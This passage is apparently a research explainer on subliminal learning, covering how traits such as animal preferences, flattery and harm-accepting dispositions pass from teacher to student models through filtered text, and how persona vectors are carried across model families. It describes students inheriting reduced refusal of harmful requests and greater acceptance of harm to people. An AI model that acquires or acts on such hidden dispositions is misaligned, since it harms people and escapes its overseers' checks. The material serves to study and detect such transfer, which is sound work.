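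That teacher's student acquired no clear preference. But when Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's dataset to 444 examples, the rate at which its student named owls fell from 36.7% to 3.9%, close to the untrained model's 2.5%. The failed transfer is therefore weak evidence about whether more text from the same teacher would transmit a preference.

### Making a null result informative

Readers can't judge a null or positive result without these details:

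- how the teacher acquired its trait
- the LoRA rank, α and learning rate, or the learning rate for full fine-tuning, and the optimiser
- the number of different examples left after filtering and the number of passes through them
- the system prompts in training and testing
- the sampling settings in the test
- the number of separately generated datasets and of training runs on each

Nief and colleagues found that using a new dataset changed the result much more than repeating the training run on the same data. Separate datasets therefore matter, because training three students on one set of stories would understate how much the results vary.

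Sampled answers can fail to show a trait that is already growing. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, then the rate jumped, even though the probability of "cat" had risen smoothly from the start. The sampler drew only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 80%, so it could not produce "cat" until it joined that group. Flattery has no single token to track, but the developer could compare the probabilities that the student and the control student assign to saved flattering and plain answers.

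A positive control is also useful. The developer could take a teacher with a trait known to transfer, such as a love of cats in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and have it write the same number of stories. The developer would then remove every story that mentions cats and train a student on the rest with the planned settings. If this student doesn't acquire the love of cats, the absence of flattery in the other student means little. If it does, the null result is more credible, although flattery may be harder to transmit.

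### Ten generations of students

If the developer uses the student as a teacher, the trait may pass to further generations. Vo and colleagues followed three such lineages of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each began with a teacher fine-tuned on 90 questions and answers about owls. Every later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained with LoRA on numbers that the previous generation produced.

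They asked each generation 20 questions about choosing an animal and counted the answers that named an owl. They also projected each generation's activation shift from the original model onto a teacher direction computed from the teachers of the other two lineages. The table gives averages over the three lineages, with the projection at layer 24 as a share of the first teacher's.

| Generation | Basis | Answers naming an owl | Projection relative to teacher |
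|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | Measured | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | Measured | 55.6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | Measured | 21.1% | 0.58 |
| 30 | Extrapolated | No estimate | 0.51 |
| 100 | Extrapolated | No estimate | 0.45 |

The original model named no owls in 300 answers. More than half of the total fall in owl answers came in the first step, the only step where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine generations, the projection fell slowly while owl answers continued to become less common.

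The figures for generations 30 and 100 come from a power law in which each doubling of the number of generations lowers the projection by about 7%. When Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to generations 1 to 7, it predicted the next three to within 0.002. That is a good short-range test, but weak support for a forecast at generation 100, ten times as far out as the last measurement. The data are also consistent with either a slow decline to zero or a decline that stops at some positive level. The owl answers were too noisy to fit any particular curve.

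The rates may not apply to other lineages. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. They also restarted from the original model each time, so a model that kept training on its own output could behave differently.

The preference also depended on the system prompt. In generation ten, out of 180 answers per prompt, the students named owls in 38 with the default prompt, 3 with a ChatGPT prompt and none with an empty one. Yet the projection was positive for every question under all three prompts, though with the empty prompt it was only about 30% as large as with the default.

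To test whether this remaining shift was related to owls, Vo and colleagues steered the original model with the shift of each generation-ten student, measured under the default prompt. Even with an empty system prompt, the steered model named owls in 18.9% of its answers. Shifts from control students produced no owl answers. The steering vector was nearly as long as a typical activation, so the test shows that the shift can produce the preference but not that the student would express it unaided.

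A positive projection alone would have been much weaker evidence. In the lineage that started from only 444 examples, the students' projections under the default prompt were 15% to 18% of their teacher's, but steering with the generation-ten student's shift at the same strengths produced no owl answers.

### Where the direction can be read and where it works

In the three main lineages, the projection onto the teacher direction was positive at all 28 layers. Vo and colleagues then steered the original model with the average direction of the three teachers, one layer at a time. They scaled the steering vector to 93% of the typical activation length at each layer.

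| Layer steered | 1 to 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming an owl (%) | 2.0 or less | 11.7 | 19.7 | 29.7 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 98.3 | 51.0 | 7.7 |

The contrast is clearest at layers 16 and 24. By generation ten, the students had kept about 58% of the teacher's projection at both layers, but steering at layer 24 produced owls in most answers, while steering at layer 16 had almost no effect on how often owls appeared. Steering at layer 16 did shorten the answers by 14%, so it was strong enough to change the output.

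Vo and colleagues read the direction at the last token of the prompt, but steered by adding it at every token the model generated. Fine-tuning can also change many layers at once, whereas steering changes the activations at one layer, and the original weights then process the result. A direction added at an early layer may therefore fade or lose its meaning before it affects the choice of words, though the experiment didn't test this.

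The layers at which steering works also depend on the trait and on how the experimenter builds the vector. Chen and colleagues chose layer 20 for most of their traits in the same Qwen model, but steering with the owl direction at that layer had almost no effect. Developers should therefore test several layers before concluding that a direction has no effect on behaviour.

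## Comparing models from different families

Suppose a Llama model wrote the stories and the student is a Qwen model. The developer can extract a flattery vector from each, but the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and their coordinates don't correspond. To compare them, the developer needs a map that predicts one model's activations from the other's.

### Fitting the map

Call the teacher A and the reference model B. Both models read the same neutral texts, and the developer records matching activations from each. The map consists of a matrix M and an offset b, chosen so that

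h_B(x) ≈ M h_A(x) + b

It should lead to the reference model, not the trained student, because the developer measures the student's shift in the reference model's coordinates.

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so the developer has to decide which activations to match. The simplest choice is the last token of each text. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, matched many positions within each text. If "1989" was a single token for one model but "198" and "9" for the other, they paired the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". This procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 sample texts for a Llama and a Qwen model. They also excluded activations with more than twice the median norm, because some of the Qwen model's activations had up to ten times the median norm, especially at the first token.

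The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which chooses M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_B(x) − M h_A(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large coefficients, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A map from 4,096 coordinates to 5,120 has about 21 million coefficients, so without a penalty it could easily fit noise. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 short texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose α using another 3,200.

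The developer then tests the map on new text. The standard score is R², the share of the variation in B's activations that the map predicts. Sadeghi and Becker's maps scored 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts for the concepts they wanted to transfer.

Part of this drop may come from the ridge penalty, which shrinks directions that vary little in the neutral text. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the penalty multiplies each coordinate's coefficients by s/(s + α), where s is the total squared variation of that coordinate. With α = 100, the coefficients keep 90% of their size when s = 900 and 20% when s = 25. Encyclopaedia articles contain little flattery, so a map fitted on them could lose much of a flattery vector. Fitting the map on neutral stories and reporting R² on stories would suit the developer's case better.

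Orthogonal Procrustes, the alternative to ridge regression, allows only rotations and reflections. The developer subtracts each model's mean activation, computes C = Σ h_B h_Aᵀ over the paired activations, and factors C into USVᵀ by singular value decomposition. The best such map is Q = UVᵀ. If the two widths differ, Q has to drop some directions of the wider space or leave some unused. Q has fewer ways to overfit than a ridge map, but it can't represent stretching between the two spaces.

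### Two rules for carrying a direction

A steering direction δ is a change in an activation. If A's activation moves from h to h + δ, the predicted activation in B moves from Mh + b to M(h + δ) + b. The offset cancels, which leaves the rule for steering:

δ_B = M δ_A

A probe w turns an activation into a score, w · h. To use A's probe in B, the developer has to translate B's activation back into A's space and score it there. If the reverse map has matrix R and offset c, the score is

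w · (R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The probe in B is therefore Rᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Sadeghi and Becker fit the reverse map separately because the forward matrix has no inverse when the widths differ.

The two rules can give very different vectors. Suppose the forward map is diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the reverse map exactly undoes it. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5) for steering and (0.5, 2) for probing. The cosine similarity between them is 2 / 4.25 = 0.47. The table shows what happens to the scores of two texts that A's probe rates equally:

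| Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score with (0.5, 2) | Score with (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 12.25 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | (2, 1.5) | 4 | 4.75 |

The probe rule preserves both scores, while the steering rule makes the texts look very different. The two rules give the same result for a pure rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse.

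A persona vector can be used to compare models or to score answers. The developer uses the forward map to compare the teacher's direction with the student's activation shift, since both are changes in activations. Scoring the student's answers as the teacher's vector would requires the probe rule.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

As mentioned in the first section, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for steering, even within one model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, with true and false answers to questions and positive and negative reviews. They computed a series of directions

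w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two class means, and Σ describes how activations vary among texts of the same class. A very large λ gives the plain difference of means, which is how researchers compute persona vectors. A smaller λ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class already differ widely.

For example, suppose the means differ by (3, 4), and texts of the same class have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. With λ = 0, the probe is (3/9, 4/1) = (0.33, 4). It gives little weight to the first coordinate, which is too noisy to help much with classification. But steering along the probe then leaves out most of the difference in the first coordinate, and the model's later layers may respond to that difference.

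Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was much closer to the difference of means than to the best probe. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did.

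The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% larger. When the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the best probe was still not the best steering direction.

In Gemma, the difference of means for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60, yet steering with it clearly changed the model's preference between answers. A developer could therefore have a flattery vector that steers the teacher well but measures flattery poorly in any model.

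### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker then carried directions between the three models, using the appropriate rule for each. They scored each carried probe by its above-chance AUROC as a share of that of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the carried probe scores 0.90, the share is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.96 − 0.50) = 87%. For steering, they compared the carried difference of means with the target's own at the same level of side effects.

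| Source and target | Truthfulness: probing kept | Truthfulness: steering kept | Sentiment: probing kept | Sentiment: steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

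Probes carried between models kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. The researchers had decided in advance to call a direction strongly shared if it kept at least 80% and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, only truthfulness carried from Llama to Gemma was strongly shared for probing and weakly shared for steering. Sentiment was strongly shared for both probing and steering from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine cases were inconclusive because steering kept between 50% and 80%.

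The gap between probing and steering is also smaller than it looks in AUROC. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a probe that starts near 1 can lose a third of the separation between classes and still keep about 85% of its above-chance score. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in 9 of the 12 cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects eight cases. Since the maps fitted the concept texts poorly, some of the steering loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

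A third concept, whether a model can answer a question correctly, gave a similar result. Carried probes kept 89% to 96% of the performance of the target's own probes. Carried steering directions kept 30% to 79% of the effect that the target's own directions had on how often it declined to answer questions it was unsure of. Probes therefore carry over better than steering directions fairly consistently, but none of the three concepts is a character trait.

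The choice of rule strongly affected the results. Probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept at most 17% of their performance, and one did worse than chance. Gemma's truthfulness vector had 62% of the effect of Llama's own vector when carried into Llama by the steering rule, but slightly reduced truthfulness when carried by the probe rule. For probing, a rotation worked about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of 12 cases. Sadeghi and Becker did not test the rotation for steering.

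A carried vector can also steer the target model without resembling the target's own vector. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of -0.17 and -0.02 with Gemma's own vector, but produced about 70% of its steering effect, probably because Gemma's difference of means contains a large component that has little to do with sentiment. If the developer carries the teacher's flattery vector to the student's reference model and finds a low cosine similarity with that model's own flattery vector, the developer still needs steering tests before concluding that the two models represent flattery differently.

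### Anchor texts as shared coordinates

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* compares directions across models without fitting a map. It describes each direction by its cosine similarities with the model's activations for 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. Because every model can process the same anchors, a direction from any model can be expressed as a list of 300 numbers and compared with those from other models.

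The quarter turn from the first section shows why this can work. It sends the persona vector (3, 4) to (-4, 3), and the cosine similarity between the two is 0. Suppose two of the anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), measured from the average anchor. Their cosines with (3, 4) are 0.6 and 0.8. The turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (-1, 0), and their cosines with (-4, 3) are again 0.6 and 0.8. The anchor coordinates stay the same because the anchors turn with the vector. If the two spaces also differ by a stretch, the anchor coordinates change.

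To steer a new model, the experimenters average a concept's anchor coordinates over several source models. If c is this average and Â is the matrix whose rows are the new model's normalised anchor activations, the steering direction is Âᵀc. This direction is a sum of the normalised anchor activations, weighted by how closely the concept matched each anchor in the source models. They need no labelled examples of the concept for the new model.

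The experimenters compared ten concepts, including refusal, toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy, in models from five families. The average cosine similarity between directions for the same concept was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but only 0.19 between these and a Gemma model. For sycophancy, similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 among the first four families and from 0.04 to 0.20 between them and Gemma.

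The 0.79 similarity is somewhat inflated because the experimenters chose each model's layer to maximise it. The paper also gives no average similarity for mismatched concepts, such as refusal in one model and sentiment in another, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity is specific to a concept. Detection results depended less on the choice of layer. Classifiers trained on the other models separated sycophantic from other prompts perfectly in the group of four (AUROC 1.00) and less well in Gemma (AUROC 0.79).

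These directions come from text the models read, not from answers they wrote while showing a trait. The sycophancy direction is therefore not quite a persona vector, and the experimenters did not steer with it. They did steer with several other concepts, using Mistral as the new model. The table gives the change between steering at strengths of -5 and +5:

| Behaviour in Mistral | Carried direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
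|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | -0.12 |

The carried directions had 45% to 71% of the effect of Mistral's own directions, roughly what Sadeghi and Becker found with fitted maps. On two other sets of harmful requests, carried refusal directions did nearly as well as Mistral's own. For gender and race bias, neither the carried directions nor Mistral's own had a consistent effect.

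The anchor method also needs few anchors and source models. Detection in Mistral was almost as accurate with 75 anchors as with 300, and two source models worked nearly as well as four. The method's main weakness is its poor result for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker's vectors from a newer Gemma model steered Llama and Qwen reasonably well, perhaps because a ridge map, unlike anchor cosines, can correct for stretching. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies used different Gemma models and concepts.

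### Crosscoders and model stitching

Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred persona vectors between model families using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each of its shared features has a direction in both models, so the features can be used to translate vectors from one model to the other. Their crosscoder had 131,072 features, some reserved for a single model, and they trained it on 100 million pairs of matching activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

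They extracted vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy from the Llama model using Chen and colleagues' method. To translate a vector, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the Qwen directions of those features, weighted by similarity:

v_Qwen = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(Qwen) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the cosine similarity between the persona vector and feature i's direction in Llama, and dᵢ(Qwen) is the same feature's direction in Qwen. Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

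No single feature closely matched a persona vector. The maximum cosine similarities were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. The crosscoder therefore hadn't learned any of the three traits as a single feature, and the translation is approximate because it leaves out everything in the vector that the ten features don't capture.

When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen with the translated sycophancy vector, its answers closely resembled those of the steered Llama model. The main text gives sample answers for sycophancy, and the other two traits are in an appendix. Sample answers show that a transfer can work, but not how often it does or how much of the effect another vector of the same length would have had. This result is the most relevant to the developer's question, but it is less well measured than the results for truthfulness and sentiment.

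The same study also used model stitching, which trains forward and reverse maps together and penalises them if they don't undo each other. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Alan Chen and colleagues (not the group that introduced persona vectors) had used stitching in 2025 to carry probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in one family. Jiralerspong and Bricken used it to look for features that don't transfer. They steered one model with a feature and the other with its stitched version, and a judge model rated how similar the effects were.

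The features that received the highest possible score for being specific to one model included alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen, American exceptionalism in Llama and, in a second pair of models, a feature that made OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refuse requests for copyrighted text. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that a model without a given direction may still have the concept. Llama, for example, may contain information about the Party's position without having a matching direction that controls its answers.

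This test may be flawed because the stitching formula, as written, adds the map's offset to the transferred feature, although the offset should cancel for a steering direction. If the experiments also added it, a large offset could have obscured some features and made them look more specific to one model than they are.

The approaches differ widely in what they need and in how closely the tests resemble the developer's case:

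| Approach | Text both models read | What the experimenters carried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge maps (Sadeghi and Becker) | 12,800 short texts | Truthfulness, sentiment and whether a question is answerable | Carried steering kept 44% to 93% for truthfulness and sentiment |
| Anchors (*Cross-Family Universality*) | 300 prompts | Ten concepts, with sycophancy tested for similarity and detection only | 45% to 71% of Mistral's own steering effect in the main tests |
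| Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Text with 100 million matched positions | Persona vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy | Similar sycophantic answers in Qwen |
| Stitching (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | A separate set of paired activations | Individual crosscoder features | Some features transferred and others did not |

A ridge map or anchors would be the sensible place to start for a single trait. Collecting activations for a crosscoder took about a day on three large GPUs, and training it took about another day on one. A crosscoder makes more sense for a developer who also wants to look for unexpected differences between the models.

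### The Qwen and OLMo test

Blank and colleagues provide evidence that trait directions are less interchangeable than these results suggest. They extracted vectors for four animals and six emotions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and again from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each model also wrote text while showing each trait, both filtered number sequences and ordinary prose. The researchers then measured whether steering a model with its own vector helped it predict the text, using

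relative reduction in loss = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering

If steering lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the reduction is 25%.

The vectors helped most reliably when a model was predicting its own text. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and did not change how well it predicted Qwen's prose. But vectors helped in every combination of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and the related OLMo-3-7B-Think. Steering the Instruct model reduced its loss by 61.3% on its own prose and by 57.3% on the Think model's prose.

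The result for numbers fits the theory that subliminal learning depends on side effects specific to one model. The result for prose is more surprising, because a vector for happiness should make happy prose easier to predict, whichever model wrote it. One possible reason is that loss depends on exact wording. Steering might make OLMo write more happily in its own style without making Qwen's phrases more likely. A judge that scored the answers for happiness would not penalise this difference in style.

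This experiment shows that two models can each have a working vector for a trait without those vectors helping either model predict the other's text. It doesn't contradict the successful transfers through maps, because it didn't transfer any vector from one model to the other.

Blank and colleagues also trained students on number sequences from the other family. These are the percentages of answers naming the teacher's favourite animal, with the untrained student's rate in brackets:

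| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

No rate rose by more than 1.3 points, and most fell. When the teacher and student were the same Qwen model, the rate for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. Even Qwen2.5 models of other sizes gained at most 0.7 points from that teacher's numbers. The Pythia experiments described earlier showed that much smaller effects can exist between different models, but these tests found no clear sign of them.

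### Shared meaning and model-specific effects

Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning by separating a vector's meaning, such as more praise for weak business plans, from side effects that differ between models, such as changes in which numbers a model chooses.

A map from model A's activations to model B's, fitted on shared text, can preserve the meaning of a trait only if both models respond to that meaning in related ways and the text contains enough examples of it. The map is fitted to predict B's activations from A's. Something that only A represents doesn't improve that prediction, so the fitting process doesn't favor a map that gives it a useful counterpart in B.

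The map can't carry over a vector's side effects, such as its effect on number choice, because they arise when A's later layers process the vector. After the transfer, B's later layers process it instead, and they may connect it to other numbers or to none. Steering vector distillation between models that share starting weights avoids this problem because the same layers process the vector in both.

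This leads to a prediction that none of these studies tested. If a developer carried OLMo's cat vector into Qwen through a good map, Qwen should name cats more often, but it should not become much better at predicting the numbers that a cat-loving OLMo teacher generates. If it did become better, some of the supposed side effects would be common to both models.

The distinction also limits what a successful vector transfer shows. If the teacher's flattery vector works in the student's reference model, the two models represent flattery in related ways, but they did so before the student was trained on any stories. To find out whether the stories had an effect, the developer still needs the student's activation shift and a control student. If the stories contain visible flattery, they could teach it to a student from any family. If they contain none, the results for number sequences suggest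 that the transfer of flattery between families would be weak or absent.

A low R² can come from real differences between the models, but also from too little text, too strong a penalty or a nonlinear relation, so it doesn't measure how model-specific a trait is either. The developer can reduce some of this uncertainty by refitting the map with more text and checking whether the carried vector improves.

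### Controls for a carried vector

The developer should test the carried vector in the reference model before using it to measure the student. As before, the strengths have to match, ideally by giving every vector the same side effect on unrelated text. The scores might look like this:

| Vector added to the reference model | Change in flattery score |
|---|---|
| The reference model's own flattery vector | +20 |
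| The teacher's flattery vector, through the map | +12 |
| The teacher's humour vector, through the map | +4 |
| The teacher's flattery vector, through a map fitted on shuffled pairs | +3 |
| A random direction | +1 |

In this example, the carried vector has 60% of the effect of the reference model's own vector, and the controls have a much smaller effect. The transfer is therefore real and reasonably specific to flattery.

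The developer shuffles the pairs by matching the teacher's activation for each text with the reference model's activation for a different text, then fits the map again. This keeps each model's typical activations but removes the link between the two models' activations for the same text. If the map fitted to shuffled pairs works nearly as well as the original, the transfer doesn't depend on shared meaning.

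As a control, Sadeghi and Becker randomly reassigned the trait labels of the source texts, recomputed the difference of means and carried the resulting vector through the real map. The 95th percentile of its cosine similarity with the target model's own vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the case. In some pairs of models, a cosine of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a map has carried the intended concept. Most of the vectors computed from the correct labels did better than this control, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81, but the two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma did not.

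Steering with a random direction of the same size shows how much any push of that size affects a model. In *Cross-Family Universality*, steering Mistral at full strength with the maths direction carried over from another model lowered its accuracy on maths problems from 64% to 3%. A random direction lowered it to 14%, so most of the drop was not specific to the maths direction.

The humour vector helps to detect an effect of general style, as it does in the tests on related checkpoints. The developer should also score each carried vector on several traits, so that a flattery vector that raises humour as much as flattery doesn't pass the test.

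A carried vector usually has no more effect than the reference model's own vector, but it can occasionally have more. On one set of harmful requests, Mistral refused 65% of the time with the carried refusal direction and 54% with its own. The carried direction may have done better because averaging over several source models removed some noise. If the model's own vector has almost no effect, the ratio of the carried vector's effect to its own becomes meaningless, because even a tiny change from the carried vector can look like a complete success.

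If the reference model's own vector works but the one mapped from the other family doesn't, the map may have failed, so the result is weak evidence about whether the two models represent flattery differently. Without a map, the developer can still measure the student's shift along the reference model's own vector and run both the teacher's and the student's answers through one fixed model.

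## Estimating how much of a student's persona came from its teacher

A student can resemble its teacher without inheriting anything from it. Inheritance means the part of the student's change that would not have happened if the teacher had lacked the trait. Suppose both the student and the teacher score high on the flattery vector after the student is trained on the ten thousand stories. The reference model may already have scored high, since developers train most assistants to be agreeable. Stories about kind, trustworthy AI characters may also make a student more agreeable no matter who writes them. Or the fine-tuning may have shifted the activations regardless of what the stories contained.

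These other effects can be much larger than the one the developer wants to measure. *Story Imprinting* includes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 chose between a charity for future generations and one for people alive today. Before training, it gave the future-focused charity a probability of 16.3%. This rose to 71.8% after training on stories in which characters from elite universities argued for the future and others argued for the present. It still rose to 69.2% when the experimenters assigned the universities at random, so almost all of the increase to 71.8% came from training on stories about this debate. The universities did matter when elite characters argued for the present and others argued for the future, which lowered the figure to 44.8%.

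The format of the training data can have a similar effect. In a pilot for *Imprinting*, a study of inherited dispositions, Tang and Yen (2026) trained a model to agree with statements expressing undesirable personality traits. The model then accepted harm to people 26.3 percentage points more often in a test of workplace decisions. For a control model trained in the same format on statements unrelated to personality or safety, the increase was 18.0 points. The format alone therefore reproduced 68% of the apparent effect, or 59% when the models reasoned before answering.

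### The matched-teacher design

To separate inheritance from these effects, the developer needs a second teacher and a second student. The flattering teacher and a matched control teacher write stories from the same prompts, and the developer applies the same filters to both sets. The developer then trains one copy of the reference model on each set, using identical settings, and keeps a third copy untrained as a baseline.

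The control teacher has to be made in the same way as the flattering one. If the teacher flatters because of a system prompt, the control should have a neutral prompt of similar length. If the teacher learned the trait through fine-tuning, the control needs comparable fine-tuning without the trait. Tang and colleagues used such "placebo" teachers in some of their animal experiments, fine-tuning them on synthetic documents that never mentioned animals.

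Suppose the developer measures every model along the flattery vector, in standard deviations above the reference model:

| Model | Position on the flattery vector |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 |
| Control teacher | 0 |
| Flattering teacher | 1.0 |
| Control teacher's student | 0.3 |
| Flattering teacher's student | 0.5 |

Without the control, it would look as if the student had picked up half of the teacher's flattery. But 0.3 of its movement also appears in the control student, so only 0.2 is attributable to the teacher's trait. As a share of the difference between the teachers, that is

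(0.5 − 0.3) / (1.0 − 0) = 20%

The remaining 0.3 doesn't all come from the subject matter. If both teachers are versions of the same model, the control student may also have picked up habits the teachers share. Training a third student on human-written stories from the same prompts would help show how much of the 0.3 comes from the author being a model, although human stories differ in other ways too.

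The developer also needs several runs. Suppose three students of the flattering teacher score 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, and three control students score 0.22, 0.31 and 0.37. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.38. In this case, six runs would be just enough to detect inheritance, but far too few to tell whether the share is nearer 5% or 35%. Each run should use newly generated stories as well as a new random seed.

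### Shares calculated from behaviour

The same calculation works with behavioural scores. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to make two chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The steered models answered harmless prompts, and students of the same model trained on the answers. The researchers then counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model complied with, and calculated

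transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (steered teacher − unsteered teacher)

For the most strongly steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The corresponding ratio for Llama-2-7B-Chat is 0.32.

The ratio is useless when the teacher has barely changed. At the weakest steering, the Qwen teacher complied with 5 requests instead of 4 and its student with 7 instead of 6, so the ratio was 1 / 1 = 1.00. That would mean complete transfer, but it is based on only one extra answer from each model. König and colleagues call this value unreliable. A developer should report the two differences alongside any ratio.

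The ratio is also not a fixed property of a pair of models. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of the requests had a student that complied with 5%, a ratio of 0.07. Stronger steering raised the student's rate abruptly to 25%. The Qwen students changed more gradually. The exact values are uncertain because there was only one student per setting, but a test with a mildly affected teacher could clearly underestimate what a more extreme one would pass on.

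### Harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers

Tang and Yen's main experiment is the closest full example of the matched-teacher design. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 unfinished scenarios, such as one about whether to take a system offline for a safety patch, using endings that avoid harm for one version and endings that accept it for the other. They also trained a control version on 22 choices with no moral content, such as metres or feet, and its harm avoidance did not differ significantly from the original model's.

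The two versions and the original model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only questions that all of them, and the control version, had answered correctly at least once. The training answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Three smaller models trained on them and then took ManagerBench, a test in which an AI agent can pursue its operational goal or avoid a stated risk to people. These are the percentages of cases in which each student avoided the harm:

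| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

In every row, the students rank in the same order as their teachers. But training on the original teacher's answers also raised harm avoidance, by 10 to 21 points. As a result, the Ministral and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher scored higher than before training, although only Ministral's rise was statistically significant. These two students were still 6 and 17 points less harm-avoiding than the original teacher's students, so someone who compared them only with the untrained models would have wrongly concluded that the harm-accepting teacher made them safer.

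A behavioural share isn't literally a fraction of a persona. The harm-avoiding teacher scored 5.7 points higher than the original teacher, but its Qwen student scored 13.2 points higher than the original teacher's student, a ratio of 2.3. The same calculation gives 0.57 for the harm-accepting teacher. The ratio can exceed 1 because a point on the test doesn't represent the same amount of disposition in a 32-billion-parameter teacher as in a 7-billion-parameter student.

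The result held up when Tang and Yen repeated the training with two more seeds, but the main results came from the seed with the largest gap between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap was 27.7 points in the main run and 18.7 and 23.2 in the repeats. For Granite, it was 23.5 points in the main run and 18.6 and 16.7 in the repeats.

When the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral and almost disappeared for Granite. The students ranked in no consistent order on two standard tests of compliance with harmful requests. They seem to have learned a way of weighing goals against harm without becoming safer or less safe in general.

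Number sequences earlier transferred almost nothing between model families, but in this experiment Ministral and Granite both changed, even though they belong to different families from the Qwen teachers. Reasoned answers can reveal a disposition much more than numbers can, even when nobody mentions safety. A developer therefore can't assume that a Llama teacher's traits won't transfer to a Qwen student through stories.

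### Inheritance without teacher-written text

Tang and Yen also trained students with on-policy distillation, which uses no text from the teachers. The students wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions, and a teacher assigned probabilities to the tokens in those answers. Training then moved each student's probabilities towards those of its teacher.

| Teacher assigning the probabilities | Qwen2.5-7B student avoids harm | Granite-4.1-8B student avoids harm |
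|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 28.4% | 33.4% |
| Original | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Harm-avoiding | 35.8% | 42.5% |

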